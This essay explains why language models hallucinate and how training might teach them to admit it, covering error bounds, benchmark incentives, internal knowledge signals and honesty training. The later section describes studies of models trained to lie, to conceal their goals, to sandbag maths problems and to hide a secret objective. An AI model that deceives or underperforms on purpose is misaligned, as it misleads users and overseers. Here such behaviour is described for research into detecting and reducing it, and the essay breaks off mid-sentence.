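# Training language models to admit their own hallucinations

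## What admitting a hallucination means, and why models guess instead

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. This process produces false sentences that read as well as true ones. A *hallucination* is a fluent statement that is false or made up and that the model presents as fact. One way to make hallucinations rarer is to give the model more knowledge or a search engine. Another is to train the model to admit what it doesn't know, without adding knowledge.

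In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn.

The model could have given a candid answer by writing "I don't know" and stopping. This is called *abstention*, which here means declining to answer before making any claim, so that nobody has a wrong date to copy. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) separates four constructs that go by this name, one of which belongs to safety evaluation. That kind of refusal is a different subject, because a model that declines to explain how to make a poison may be able to give a correct answer.

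The model could also have given a date with a probability attached: "3 July, but I'd put that at one percent." It would then need good *calibration*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence, about 70 percent should be correct. A well-calibrated model can still give false dates. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the paper published in *Nature*, that a model which always answers wrongly and always states 0 percent confidence has no calibration error. A user who ignores the percentages would get only false information from such a model.

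Or suppose that the model has already said 3 July, and the user asks whether it really knows that. "No, I made that date up" is an *after-the-fact admission*, a statement that an answer already given was wrong or invented. This is a different task from holding back, because the question is about the model's own earlier words. It's also easy to fake, since a model could take back every answer it's questioned about, including a correct one about Einstein's birthday. An admission is therefore only useful if the model makes it after wrong answers and not after right ones.

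### Lie, guess and sincere mistake

A model can give the same wrong date while in quite different internal states. In a *lie*, it outputs 3 July even though something in its internal state encodes that this date is wrong. In a *guess*, it has no settled belief about the date. In a *sincere mistake*, it represents the wrong date as true, perhaps because that date appeared often in its training text.

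Asking again helps to tell guesses from sincere mistakes. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a paper on measuring uncertainty, describes *confabulation* as answers that are arbitrary or that contradict each other across repeated attempts, a sign that no stable belief lies behind them. Three dates in three attempts fit that well. The test only works in one direction, though. A student who fills in "C" whenever he is stuck is guessing, and very consistently, and a model can have a favourite default as well. (1 January looks rather like one.)

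The distinction matters for training because lying and guessing need different fixes. A lying model already has the information it needs to answer honestly, so more facts won't help. Training has to change which answers are rewarded, and a grader who can't spot the lie will keep rewarding it. A guessing model should report its uncertainty, so training has to teach it to say "I don't know" based on whatever trace of that uncertainty it carries.

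A sincere mistake is harder to correct because the model is confident in its wrong answer. Checking that confidence won't reveal the error, so the correction has to come from outside the model, such as from better text, a search result, or an answer key. A trainer could use the answer key to train the model to say "I don't know" on such questions. But internally, these mistakes look just like things the model does know, so this training would probably also cause *over-refusal*, where the model abstains on questions it would have answered correctly.

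Some errors don't fit any of these neatly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions with two similar scientists as options, where one decisive fact rules out one of them. In the motivating example, the model has to pick the physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity, and the options are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may still pick Einstein, because text about relativity is overwhelmingly about him. Across 2,925 questions and eight model configurations, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% when the options were bare names. Models made many of these errors even though they got the relevant facts right when asked about them separately.

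In an everyday example of the problem, many models asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. Hu and colleagues also prove that the more frequent association wins in such cases, but the proof assumes that the prompt doesn't shift weight between the two candidates, so their argument rests mostly on the experiment. If they are right, these models had the knowledge and failed to use it. Saying "I don't know" isn't an obvious remedy for that, but checking the answer afterwards might be, since the models already have the relevant facts.

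### The three stages of training

Developers build a model in stages, starting with *pretraining* on an enormous body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training step raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Training minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, the average of $-\log \hat p$ over the real text, where $\hat p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, points out that none of the text is labelled true or false. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues any text plausibly and has no particular habit of answering questions.

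The next stage is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers continue the same next-token training on dialogues that contain the replies they want. The model learns to imitate those replies, and if enough of them read "I don't know", it learns to write that too. But the replies are usually fixed in advance, without checking what this particular model knows. If a reply gives a birthday that the model never learned, training on it pushes the model slightly toward stating birthdays it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

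In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers. A grader, which may be a person, another model or a program with an answer key, scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to write the ideal reply, so what the model learns depends on the scoring. If a correct final number earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, "I don't know" never earns anything. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* discusses a case in which reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, made hallucination about software tools worse, although the training had nothing to do with tools. The paper suggests that the model learned to always produce a number, and that this policy carried over to requests it should have declined. This explanation seems only partly plausible to me, because a rise in one kind of error doesn't by itself show which habit caused it.

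### Why true text still produces errors

A model can give a false birthday even if its training data contains no false text. Kalai and colleagues assume in their analysis that every training document is true, and errors still appear. A model can avoid errors entirely by answering "I don't know" to everything or by reciting training documents word for word. But either kind of model fits the distribution of language poorly, and pretraining aims for a good fit.

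The proof goes through an easier task, telling valid statements from invalid ones. Divide all plausible strings into valid ones, $\mathcal V$, and errors, $\mathcal E$. Now set a test in which half the items come from the (entirely true) training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can sit this test: count a string as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, and as an error otherwise. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of items it gets wrong ("iiv" is short for "is it valid") and $\text{err}$ for the share of the model's own output that is erroneous. Then

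$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta .$$

The factor of 2 comes from looking at the two ways to fail the test:

- The model passes an error as valid. That string had weight $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ in the test, but the model generates it with probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, which is at least twice as much.
- The model rejects true statements, which together make up a share $s$ of the training text and so $s/2$ of the test. If the model's output matches the training text in overall proportions, about a share $s$ of that output also comes from below the threshold. True statements can't fill it, because there are at most $|\mathcal V|$ of them down there, each with probability at most $1/|\mathcal E|$. The rest has to be false.

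For birthdays, $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because if it were large, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would lower the loss.

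Kalai and colleagues call a model calibrated when $\delta$ is small. Calibration in this sense concerns how often the model produces certain strings, not the confidence it states. An assistant that says "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text has a large $\delta$, but its stated confidence can still be perfectly accurate.

So errors should cluster where validity is hard to learn. Spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, and ten thousand of them tell you nothing about the next one. For facts of this kind, with each answer drawn at random, the paper proves a second bound. Let $\text{sr}$, the singleton rate, be the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training samples $N$. With probability at least 99%,

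$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c|\mathcal E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta ,$$

where $\mathcal E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who has logged many species only once should expect more new species tomorrow, and the share of one-off sightings estimates how much of the future is still unseen. In the same way, facts that appear once indicate how many facts don't appear at all.

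Suppose that 20% of birthday samples are one-offs. With 100 million samples, the two middle terms total about two percentage points, leaving a minimum error rate of roughly 18%, less $\delta$. With ten thousand samples, the third term alone is 0.9, which makes the bound uninformative. The bound is also uninformative for country capitals, which every large corpus repeats many times, and base models rarely get those wrong.

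Follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the relationship between singleton rate and hallucination, according to Kalai and colleagues. But Kalai and colleagues concede that invented references are hard to explain this way. Publications tend to be mentioned in several places, such as a personal page, a CV and other papers' bibliographies, so their singleton rate should be low, yet fake references are among the best-known hallucinations. They suggest that these occur because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

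The singleton bound also covers only errors from guessing, and falsehoods that a model learns from its training data add to them. *Innovation* (2026), a theory paper, examines the earlier Kalai and Vempala framework behind the bound and notes that the framework treats as a "fact" whatever the training distribution can produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 paper does separate valid strings from errors, but it assumes that the training text contains only valid strings and gives no formal treatment of falsehoods copied from the data.

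A finished assistant still doesn't have to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues observe that a system would never hallucinate if it used a question-answer database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system has to give up matching the training text, which later stages of training allow.

### Why the later stages leave the guesses in

Most tests of language models reward guessing, because they mark answers right or wrong and give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model that guesses someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, but it gets nothing if it abstains. Kalai and colleagues show that under such grading, abstaining is never the best choice, however uncertain the model is.

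"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also examines ten influential benchmarks, drawn from four leaderboards as of mid-2025. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". Among them are GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams; SWE-bench, which grades software repairs by whether they pass tests; and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply with factual errors can score 5 or 6. The paper proposes keeping these benchmarks but adding penalties for wrong answers, tied to a confidence target stated in the question.

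Developers choose data, methods and finished models by their benchmark scores, so benchmarks encourage hallucinations even though, as OpenAI concedes, they do not directly cause them. In an experiment added to the 2026 version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models answer each question twice and abstain when the answers disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers, but their accuracy also fell, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who chooses methods by accuracy would therefore reject this one.

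That is decent evidence that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show how much hallucination the incentive accounts for. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the theory includes both inability and incentive as causes and never separates them empirically. The paper's pre-registered design compares obscure but real items with unanswerable ones. The model is about equally poor at retrieving an answer in both cases, but the honest reply differs.

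*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive explanation almost entirely. It argues that a model has no mechanism for detecting that a statement lacks grounding, so it can't tell when to abstain, and a trained "I don't know" is just another token sequence that certain contexts trigger. If this were the full explanation, rewarding abstention would be almost pointless.

The experiments point to something in between. When Kalai and colleagues told the four models how much credit abstaining would earn, the models abstained more as the credit rose, which suggests they had some usable signal. But they didn't abstain nearly enough. Without the double-answer method, all four would have scored better at the two strictest settings by never answering.

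### The case for calling them guesses

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander objects to the word "hallucination" and argues that models guess as students do in exams. A student who doesn't know the answer fills in a bubble anyway, because a blank earns nothing. Few students would invent a whole essay about the cotton gin, with a made-up historian, because the tiny chance of being right isn't worth the embarrassment. Embarrassment doesn't deter models, and over trillions of tokens even wild guesses are sometimes right. Alexander thinks the real puzzle is why models ever *don't* hallucinate, and he answers that companies reduce the rate after pretraining until they find it acceptable.

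This is right about the birthday case and about the default. It is less accurate about pretraining, which matters to anyone who wants to train the habit away. Alexander says that training rewards a correct guess and doesn't punish a wrong one. Under cross-entropy loss, though, any probability the model puts on wrong tokens raises its loss, because it leaves less for the right token. Asked to complete "my friend Mr.", the model does best by spreading its probability over surnames in their true proportions. If it put everything on "Smith", its loss would be enormous whenever the name was different. The base model's output includes these probabilities, but the false assertion arises when software draws one name from the distribution and prints it without them. Wrong guesses go unpunished when reinforcement learning or a leaderboard scores answers only as right or wrong.

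Alexander's first title was "Lies, Not Hallucinations". He reports that researchers see features related to deception inside models as they hallucinate, but friends talked him out of the title because the model isn't hiding a better answer. That objection is reasonable, but a guess at long odds, stated as fact, is close to a lie. A model that gives 3 July a probability of 1 in 365 represents that answer as almost certainly false, so it misreports its confidence when it states the date as fact. The deception features don't settle whether hallucinations are lies, since such features might also respond to fiction or role-play.

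The essay also doesn't account for confident errors. A model may repeat a popular misconception it has absorbed, or pick Einstein over Fermi despite having all the facts it needs. In neither case is it guessing, so penalizing wrong guesses would do much less to prevent these errors.

### A simple behaviour that training doesn't deliver

The behaviour a trainer wants is easy to describe. OpenAI's published specification for its models, as Kalai and colleagues summarise it, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. A trainer can reward this behaviour with three scores in that order, as long as abstaining scores far enough above a wrong answer to discourage unlikely guesses. (If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining 0.001 and a wrong answer 0, a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday still has a higher expected score than abstaining.) Yet DeepSeek-V3 gave three birthdays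 in a row despite explicit permission not to answer. Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help either. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites work by Kirichenko and colleagues in which extra computation made abstention worse, because the model used the additional text to invent context missing from the question.

Training a model to say "I don't know" is hard partly because whether that answer is right depends on the model. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can say so, whereas a model that knows some has to work out how confident to be in its answer. Similarly, "I don't know" is the right reply to the question about Kalai's birthday for DeepSeek-V3, but it may be wrong for a model that retained the date. Nobody can write that training example, or score the answer fairly, without first finding out what the particular model knows.

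## Finding out what the model knows

Finding out what a model knows is arguably easy. Birthday questions have known answers, so a script can label each one "known" or "unknown" by asking DeepSeek-V3 ten times and counting the correct answers. The model may not have to learn much either. If its internal activity already differs depending on whether it has stored a person's birthday, training only has to connect that difference to the words "I don't know".

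Evidence supports both halves of this argument. How well the plan works depends on how reliably the internal signal separates known from unknown, and so far it is only moderately reliable.

### Evidence for an internal signal

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, looked for such a signal in Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. In one test they showed a model an answer it had proposed, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability it gave to "true". Without worked examples in the prompt, this probability was mostly near 50 percent, which made it uninformative. With twenty examples it was reasonably well calibrated. On short-answer tasks it improved further when the prompt also listed other answers the model had given to the same question.

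In their other test, the model estimated whether it knew the answer before giving one. They added a small output layer that reads the model's internal state at the end of a question and returns P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They then trained the model and this layer on the model's own record of right and wrong answers on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. On new trivia questions, P(IK) reached an *AUROC* of 0.864. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model knows gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one it doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

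P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. It was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although the training had used only questions without added context.

Transfer to other kinds of task was weaker. Training on trivia alone gave an AUROC of 0.624 on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K and 0.606 on a story-completion task. Adding story completion, simple arithmetic and Python programming to the training raised the GSM8K figure to 0.752, with GSM8K still excluded from training. These models are now old and small, but the same check is worth running on any model that will be trained on trivia and used on other tasks.

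It's less clear that P(IK) measures *self*-knowledge. An obscure rodeo question is hard for every model, so a general sense of difficulty would produce much the same scores. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size with different pretraining data. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only it answered correctly and 0.408 on questions that only model B answered correctly. This difference suggests that the score partly reflected what the particular model knew, but only slightly.

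Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, are more sceptical on this point. They found that Mistral 7B, once trained for the task, often predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2 7B did. This is only partly a problem for trainers, because a model that abstains on generally hard questions will usually be right to do so. It will go wrong where its own knowledge is unusual, for instance on an obscure fact that its developers included in fine-tuning.

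The same paper has the most encouraging result on how much data is needed. Kapoor and colleagues trained models to predict whether an answer was correct, using between 200 and about 20,000 graded answers. Around 1,000 were enough to beat simpler methods and were almost as valuable as 20,000, with diminishing returns after about 5,000. The training needed a penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions. This penalty cut the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy from 29.9 percentage points to 10.8, but barely changed the AUROC, which rose from 0.702 to 0.716. A thousand graded answers are therefore enough to train a usable but imprecise predictor.

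### A default that familiar names switch off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, produces the reply "I apologize, but I cannot find a definitive record". They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the network from 30 million *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to a concept a person can name. They tested the resulting hypotheses by turning features up or down in the real model.

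Lindsey and colleagues asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays. Outside the chat format, the model completes the sentence with "Pickleball", a plausible guess. In a chat, it declines to answer. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any chat. For Michael Jordan, features tied to his name activate a "known answer" group, which suppresses the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". Batkin's name doesn't activate the "known answer" group, so the "can't answer" features stay active.

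The interventions mostly fit this explanation. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport (chess, in one case). When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words like "Underspecified". *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had earlier found similar signals for athletes and films with a different technique, and could use them to steer a model into refusing. This is good evidence for the easy case, because ordinary fine-tuning seems to have connected a recognition signal to a refusal here.

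But a model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, probably because the name was familiar, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Trainers should test for the same failure with other questions that pair a famous person with an obscure fact, because a test set of invented names would miss it.

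The circuit is probably only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not make the model refuse, and many interventions needed strengths far above the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues also say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

### Estimating the success rate by sampling

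To connect any such signal to "I don't know", a trainer needs labels. These come from the *success rate*, $p$, which is the chance that the model's answer to a given question is correct. The procedure is simple:

1. Put the question to the model $k$ times, with enough randomness in the sampling that the answers can differ.
2. Grade each answer against the key, by comparing strings or by using another language model as the grader.
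3. Estimate $\hat p = c/k$, where $c$ is the number of correct answers.
4. Choose a cut-off $t$. Label the question "answer" if $\hat p \ge t$, and "I don't know" otherwise.

Suppose that the model gets 7 out of 10 right. The standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{k}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{10}} \approx 0.14,$$

and a 95% interval for the true $p$ runs from about 0.40 to 0.89. With a cut-off of 0.6, this question gets the label "answer", but the model may well get it wrong more often than right.

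With ten samples per question, questions near the cut-off are often mislabelled. A question with a true $p$ of 0.7 gets five or fewer right in about 15% of tests and is labelled "I don't know". One with a true $p$ of 0.5 gets six or more right in 38% of tests and is labelled "answer". At 0.55, the two labels are about equally likely. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples, and getting it down to 0.05 takes 84 samples at a success rate of 0.7. The formula is also misleading when all ten samples are right or all ten are wrong, because it gives a standard error of zero, yet a question with a true $p$ of 0.8 gets all ten right in about 11% of tests.

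This noise matters less than it seems for any single question. If the trainer sets $t$ where answering and abstaining are equally good, a wrong label on a question whose $p$ is close to $t$ does almost no harm. More harmful mistakes are rare, since a question with a true $p$ of 0.9 falls below the 0.6 cut-off about once in 600 tests. The noise does more harm across the dataset, because very similar questions get opposite labels, and a trainer who scores the finished model by agreement with those labels will count errors that no method could have avoided.

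Kadavath and colleagues avoided using a cut-off. They drew 30 answers per question, and if 20 were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". Under cross-entropy loss, the best prediction for that question is a two-thirds probability of "I know", so the noise averages out over similar questions. A trainer who needs a firm label could instead draw ten answers per question, then draw more only for questions where the share of right answers is near the cut-off.

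More samples won't remove a bias, though. If the grader rejects a correct answer because of its spelling, it will reject it all ten times. Lucky guesses are another source of bias. Naming a random integer when asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 succeeds about 75% of the time, an example Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans. Similarly, a model that knows nothing scores 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions by guessing.

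The estimate $\hat p$ also depends on the sampling settings, so it should use the settings that the finished model will run with. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so all ten samples are the same and $\hat p$ can only be 0 or 1. At a higher temperature, 40% of the samples might give the right answer while the rest are split among many wrong ones. Then $\hat p = 0.4$, even though a user running the model at temperature zero would probably get the right answer every time.

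Labels also become outdated. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point out that a fixed dataset records what the model knew before training, while training changes the model. If the model has since learned a fact labelled "I don't know", the label teaches it to say it doesn't know something it does.

### Reading the signal without an answer key

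Graded sampling can produce labels, but it can't help with a live question, which has no answer key. A substitute is to sample several answers and measure how far they agree. Kapoor and colleagues drew ten answers, grouped them by meaning, and took each group's share as the confidence in that answer. This requires generating ten answers per question and making comparisons whose number grows with the square of the sample size. In their tests the confidence could be well calibrated, but it separated right from wrong answers very weakly. The method also misses mistakes that the model repeats consistently.

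A *probe* takes much less computation to run. It is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the answer is correct, while the model itself stays unchanged. It needs graded examples and access to the model's weights, but it adds almost no computation per question because the model produces the activations anyway. Kapoor and colleagues found that probes beat the simpler methods on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, they got better results by also training a small set of added weights that adjust the model's internal features, which took one to three GPU-days per run. These estimators also transferred from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, but the probes did not. A classifier using general-purpose text embeddings, which contain nothing from inside the model, did about as well as a probe, so a working probe is weak evidence that the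 model has any special access to its own knowledge.

Asking the model directly takes one short reply and doesn't require access to its weights. When Kapoor and colleagues asked for a confidence percentage, the percentages ranked answers about as well as the weaker trained estimators. But they didn't match how often the answers were right, even after rescaling. *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals* (2024) found that asking works poorly on Llama-2-Chat models. The best prompt scored 64.2 on the paper's measure of telling known from unknown trivia, against 75.0 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on its own token probabilities.

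That training used no answer key. The researchers took the lowest token probability in each answer as its confidence, labelled the top 20% of questions "known" and the bottom 10% "unknown", and dropped the rest. Confidence was a decent signal of correctness, since answers below 0.4 were mostly wrong and correct answers usually scored near 1. Compared with training on graded labels, the method did better on unfamiliar datasets but worse on TriviaQA itself. It may not extend beyond short factual answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that the probability of a whole answer generally doesn't predict correctness in open-ended replies, because the model spreads its probability over many phrasings of the same point.

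Graded sampling is the best source of labels for training abstention on checkable questions, because it only has to be done once and the answer key exposes errors that the model repeats consistently. A probe is a sensible test to run before training. If neither a probe nor a lightly fine-tuned estimator can separate the questions labelled as ones the model can answer from those labelled as ones it can't, the model being trained will probably struggle to do so as well.

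### Where known and unknown overlap

Some of the overlap would remain even if we could measure $p$ exactly. A question with $p = 0.6$ is neither known nor unknown, so we still couldn't be sure whether the next answer would be right. Abstaining on a hundred such questions prevents about 40 wrong answers and loses about 60 correct ones.

The rest of the overlap arises because the signal is wrong on particular questions. Some correct answers look doubtful because the model stored the fact only weakly, while wrong answers it has learned as fact look like knowledge. Training the model to abstain on those mistakes could make it refuse questions it would have answered correctly, unless it just memorises which questions to refuse.

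Yona and colleagues collect measurements of how poorly models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Published AUROC values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. One method averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, and GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies, where many of the facts are rare. These models are no longer current, and better ones may score higher. Yona and colleagues stress that good calibration doesn't solve this problem. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which questions to skip.

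They conclude that abstention imposes a "utility tax". Their main result is that cutting wrong answers from 25% of all questions to 5% means giving up 52% of the correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss would still be about 28%, and it would become negligible only at 0.95 or above. They also plot the results of leading models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, and find no model that combines high accuracy with few errors. Developers have had little reason to aim for that combination while benchmarks reward guessing, so its absence partly reflects their choices and is weaker evidence of a utility tax than it looks.

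Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has opponents. Models may represent truth better than current probes can detect, in which case the tax would shrink as the probes improve. Yona and colleagues doubt that one representation covers the whole range of rare facts.

### Testing the size of the tax

The 52% comes from simulated data. Yona and colleagues drew confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, chosen to resemble published results. If the model abstains below a score of $\tau$, their distributions imply that

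$$\text{share of wrong answers kept} = (1-\tau)^{1.3}, \qquad \text{share of right answers lost} = \tau^{1.8}.$$

Going from 25% to 5% means keeping a fifth of the wrong answers, which puts $\tau$ at about 0.71 and the loss at 54%, close to the reported figure. The same formulas give a prediction for any other cut in errors, so we can compare the simulation with real models.

*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of making models abstain on TriviaQA. *Self-consistency* abstains when sampled answers disagree. *Knowledge probing* trains the model to abstain on questions it previously got wrong and, despite its name, involves no probe. VeriFY, the paper's own method, trains the model to question its first answer and to abstain if a second attempt contradicts it. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, next to the loss that the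 simulation predicts for the same proportional cut in wrong answers.

| Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA | Correct | Wrong | Right answers lost to abstention | Loss predicted by the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% | – | – |
| Self-consistency | 74.0% | 11.3% | 6% | 19% |
| VeriFY (best-scoring variant) | 74.7% | 10.0% | 6% | 24% |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 17% | 39% |

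Every row shows some loss of correct answers, but the loss is well under half of what the simulation predicts. VeriFY more than halved the wrong answers and turned only 6% of the originally correct ones into abstentions. Its overall share of correct answers fell by even less, 2.3 percentage points, so the model must also have correctly answered some questions it used to get wrong. Those gains make the comparison slightly too favorable, because the simulation cannot turn a wrong answer into a right one.

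TriviaQA is also a favorable test. Its questions are mostly about well-known things, whereas Yona and colleagues are concerned with rare facts, and VeriFY trained on questions from the same collection. Other models lost far more correct answers. With self-consistency, Llama-3.1-8B went from 14.8% wrong answers to 2.1% but lost 27% of its correct ones. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B went from 40.5% to 1.7% but lost 73%. So Yona and colleagues are right that with imperfect separation, abstention sacrifices many correct answers, but a trainer shouldn't assume the loss will be half. It depends on the model, the questions and above all how few errors the trainer will accept, so it has to be measured each time.

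They propose answering the doubtful questions with an honest hedge, so that the user gets the 60 correct answers along with a warning about the 40 wrong ones. The warning has to track the model's internal confidence, which they measure by how often repeated samples contradict the answer. They report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to this confidence and 1 means it matches perfectly. Hedging also doesn't help with errors that the model makes with full confidence, because an accurate report of that confidence would still present the false answer as fact.

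## Whether general honesty training is enough

Labelling questions by what a particular model knows takes many samples, and the labels become outdated as training changes the model. Trainers could skip this work if honesty is a single trait, because training the model to be honest wherever examples are easy to get should also lead it to admit its hallucinations. But if honesty is a bundle of separate habits, the model will admit hallucinations only after it is trained to do so specifically.

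Both views are about *transfer*, which is when a trained behaviour appears in situations unlike the training data, and both are sensible. A language model has read about a vast number of honest and dishonest people, so it may well represent honesty as one general characteristic. A few hundred examples could then shift the whole assistant toward it, much as a novelist who decides that a character is honest will rewrite all of her dialogue. The argument for the other view is that training examples show only behaviour, and several traits usually fit the same behaviour. A model that learns to confess when a user asks "Was that true?" may have become more honest, but it may also have learned to give in whenever someone challenges it.

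### Honesty training that reduced unrelated lies

The best evidence that honesty training carries over to new settings comes from Anthropic. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) uses five settings in which a model makes statements it believes to be false. Two settings use prompts to put pressure on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a commercial model. The other three use models further trained to lie or to conceal something. The models lied about plain facts in some settings and about their own instructions or goals in others.

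For the training data, the researchers had Sonnet 3.7 generate about 10,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) that push a model to deceive its users. In half of the examples, a user asks the model whether it has deceptive goals, and it says that it does. In the other half, the model has already deceived the user and admits this when asked. For example, a car-repair assistant instructed to play down dangerous faults tells a driver that grinding brakes are nothing to worry about. When the driver asks whether that advice was honest, the assistant admits that it wasn't.

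The training data included no labels from the five test settings, because honesty matters most where nobody can check the answer. Supervised fine-tuning on this data raised the average share of honest responses from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. Training alone therefore removed about a third of the dishonest responses, and training and prompting together removed about half.

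Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on honesty data had a clearly larger effect on lying than fine-tuning on code, general instruction-following data or web text. They made this comparison because three of the models had only recently learned their lies, and any further training might have disrupted them. The result is fairly convincing evidence that training for honesty in one place can reduce lies in another.

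The effect was uneven, though. The best combination reached or came close to 80% honesty in three settings, but it recovered only 58% of the hidden ability of a model trained to solve maths problems worse than it could. It helped least with a model trained to conceal its own goals. The researchers acknowledge that half of the training data resembled one of the test settings. Much of this honesty was available without any training. In four of the five settings, four attempts with the best honesty prompt were more likely to produce at least one honest response than a single attempt with the fine-tuned model. One honest response in four may be enough for an auditor who can verify a confession, but it is less useful to someone who asks a question only once.

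### From school questions to secret objectives

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, got an even larger effect from much less data. Their method, *self-report fine-tuning* (SRFT), is supervised training on short dialogues in which the model gives a right or wrong answer and then says truthfully which it was:

1. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, writes 385 high-school questions in 12 subjects, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Another model checks them.
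2. Each question goes into two dialogues, one for each answer, which makes 770 in total. For example, the user asks for the term for the death of cells through injury or disease. The assistant replies "necrosis", which is right, or "apoptosis", which is wrong.
3. The user then asks whether that answer was true, and the assistant says truthfully whether it was.
4. The trainer fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on all of the assistant's turns, so that the model learns to produce the wrong answers as well as the admissions.

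On new questions of the type it was trained on, the model gave false answers 39% of the time, but 96% of its reports on whether an answer was true were correct.

Li and colleagues then tested the model on long tasks in which it had a secret objective and instructions never to reveal it. In control runs it had no such objective. Afterwards they asked it directly, and scored the replies with F1, which combines *precision* (how many of the confessions are true) and *recall* (how many of the secret objectives the model confesses):

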